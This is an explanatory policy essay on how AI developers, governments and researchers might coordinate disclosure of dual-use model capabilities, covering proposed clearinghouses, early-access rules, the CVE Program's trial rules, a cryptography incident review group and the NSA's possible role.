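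*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a clearinghouse to which AI developers would report abilities that could be used both to cause harm and to prevent it. The clearinghouse would warn the government agencies and private organisations that could prepare defences. The companies already have a similar arrangement among themselves, under an information-sharing agreement they signed through the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists offensive hacking among the "capabilities of concern" that it covers. But customers and independent researchers have no right to see what the companies exchange.

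Aspen Digital calls for public rules on who gets early access to a powerful model, what they must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and who enforces it. Without such rules, it argues, an AI company may overlook whole sectors, such as power grids, whose specialised systems it does not know. The proposal's four authors all work for Comcast, a communications company that would probably qualify for access, but their concern about favouritism is still reasonable. *Policy Pulse* mentions warnings that selective access to Mythos might break competition law, because companies with access can protect their products sooner than their rivals.

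Early warning also helps only if defenders can act on it. According to *Policy Pulse*, Mythos had found thousands of zero-days by the time Anthropic announced it, and more than 99% of them were still unfixed. In its trial rules, the CVE Program, which catalogues software flaws, therefore asks people who find flaws with AI to notify the software's maker before publication and to propose a fix where feasible.

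A weakness in cryptography is harder to handle because no single maker can fix it and millions of systems may depend on the same mathematics. The Cryptography Incident Review Group hopes to advise on such cases. Its members serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* reported that, at its launch, the group had not explained how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The group can assess only what a company or government agrees to show it.

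Peikert, a member of the group, wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their best models and to publish failed attacks. If nobody knows which ciphers the models have failed to break, he argues, people may abandon sound ones out of fear (Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*). In its first statement, quoted by thezvi, the group similarly asked labs to say how much effort they had put into each attack. A list of failures could save attackers some work, but it would help defenders more, because they have to choose now which cipher to trust.

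In July, Matthew Green thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world was already replacing its public-key encryption (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Companies and governments could also say more about what they are keeping secret. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* proposes short, dated statements of what is known, what remains confidential and whether anyone needs to act. Its example is the asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency lowered its estimate of the asteroid's chance of impact from 2.8% to 0.001% within a week, and explained the change as it went. Astronomers could publish their measurements, but a cryptographer who explains a warning too fully may reveal the attack.

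The hardest problem is what role the NSA should have in a clearinghouse. A clearinghouse needs people who can judge whether a new attack works, and the NSA employs many of them. But if it took part, the agency would learn of every serious weakness before the public and could use some of them while defenders were still preparing. The President's Review Group had wanted to split the agency because of this kind of conflict, but the June 2026 order gave it a central role in judging new models.
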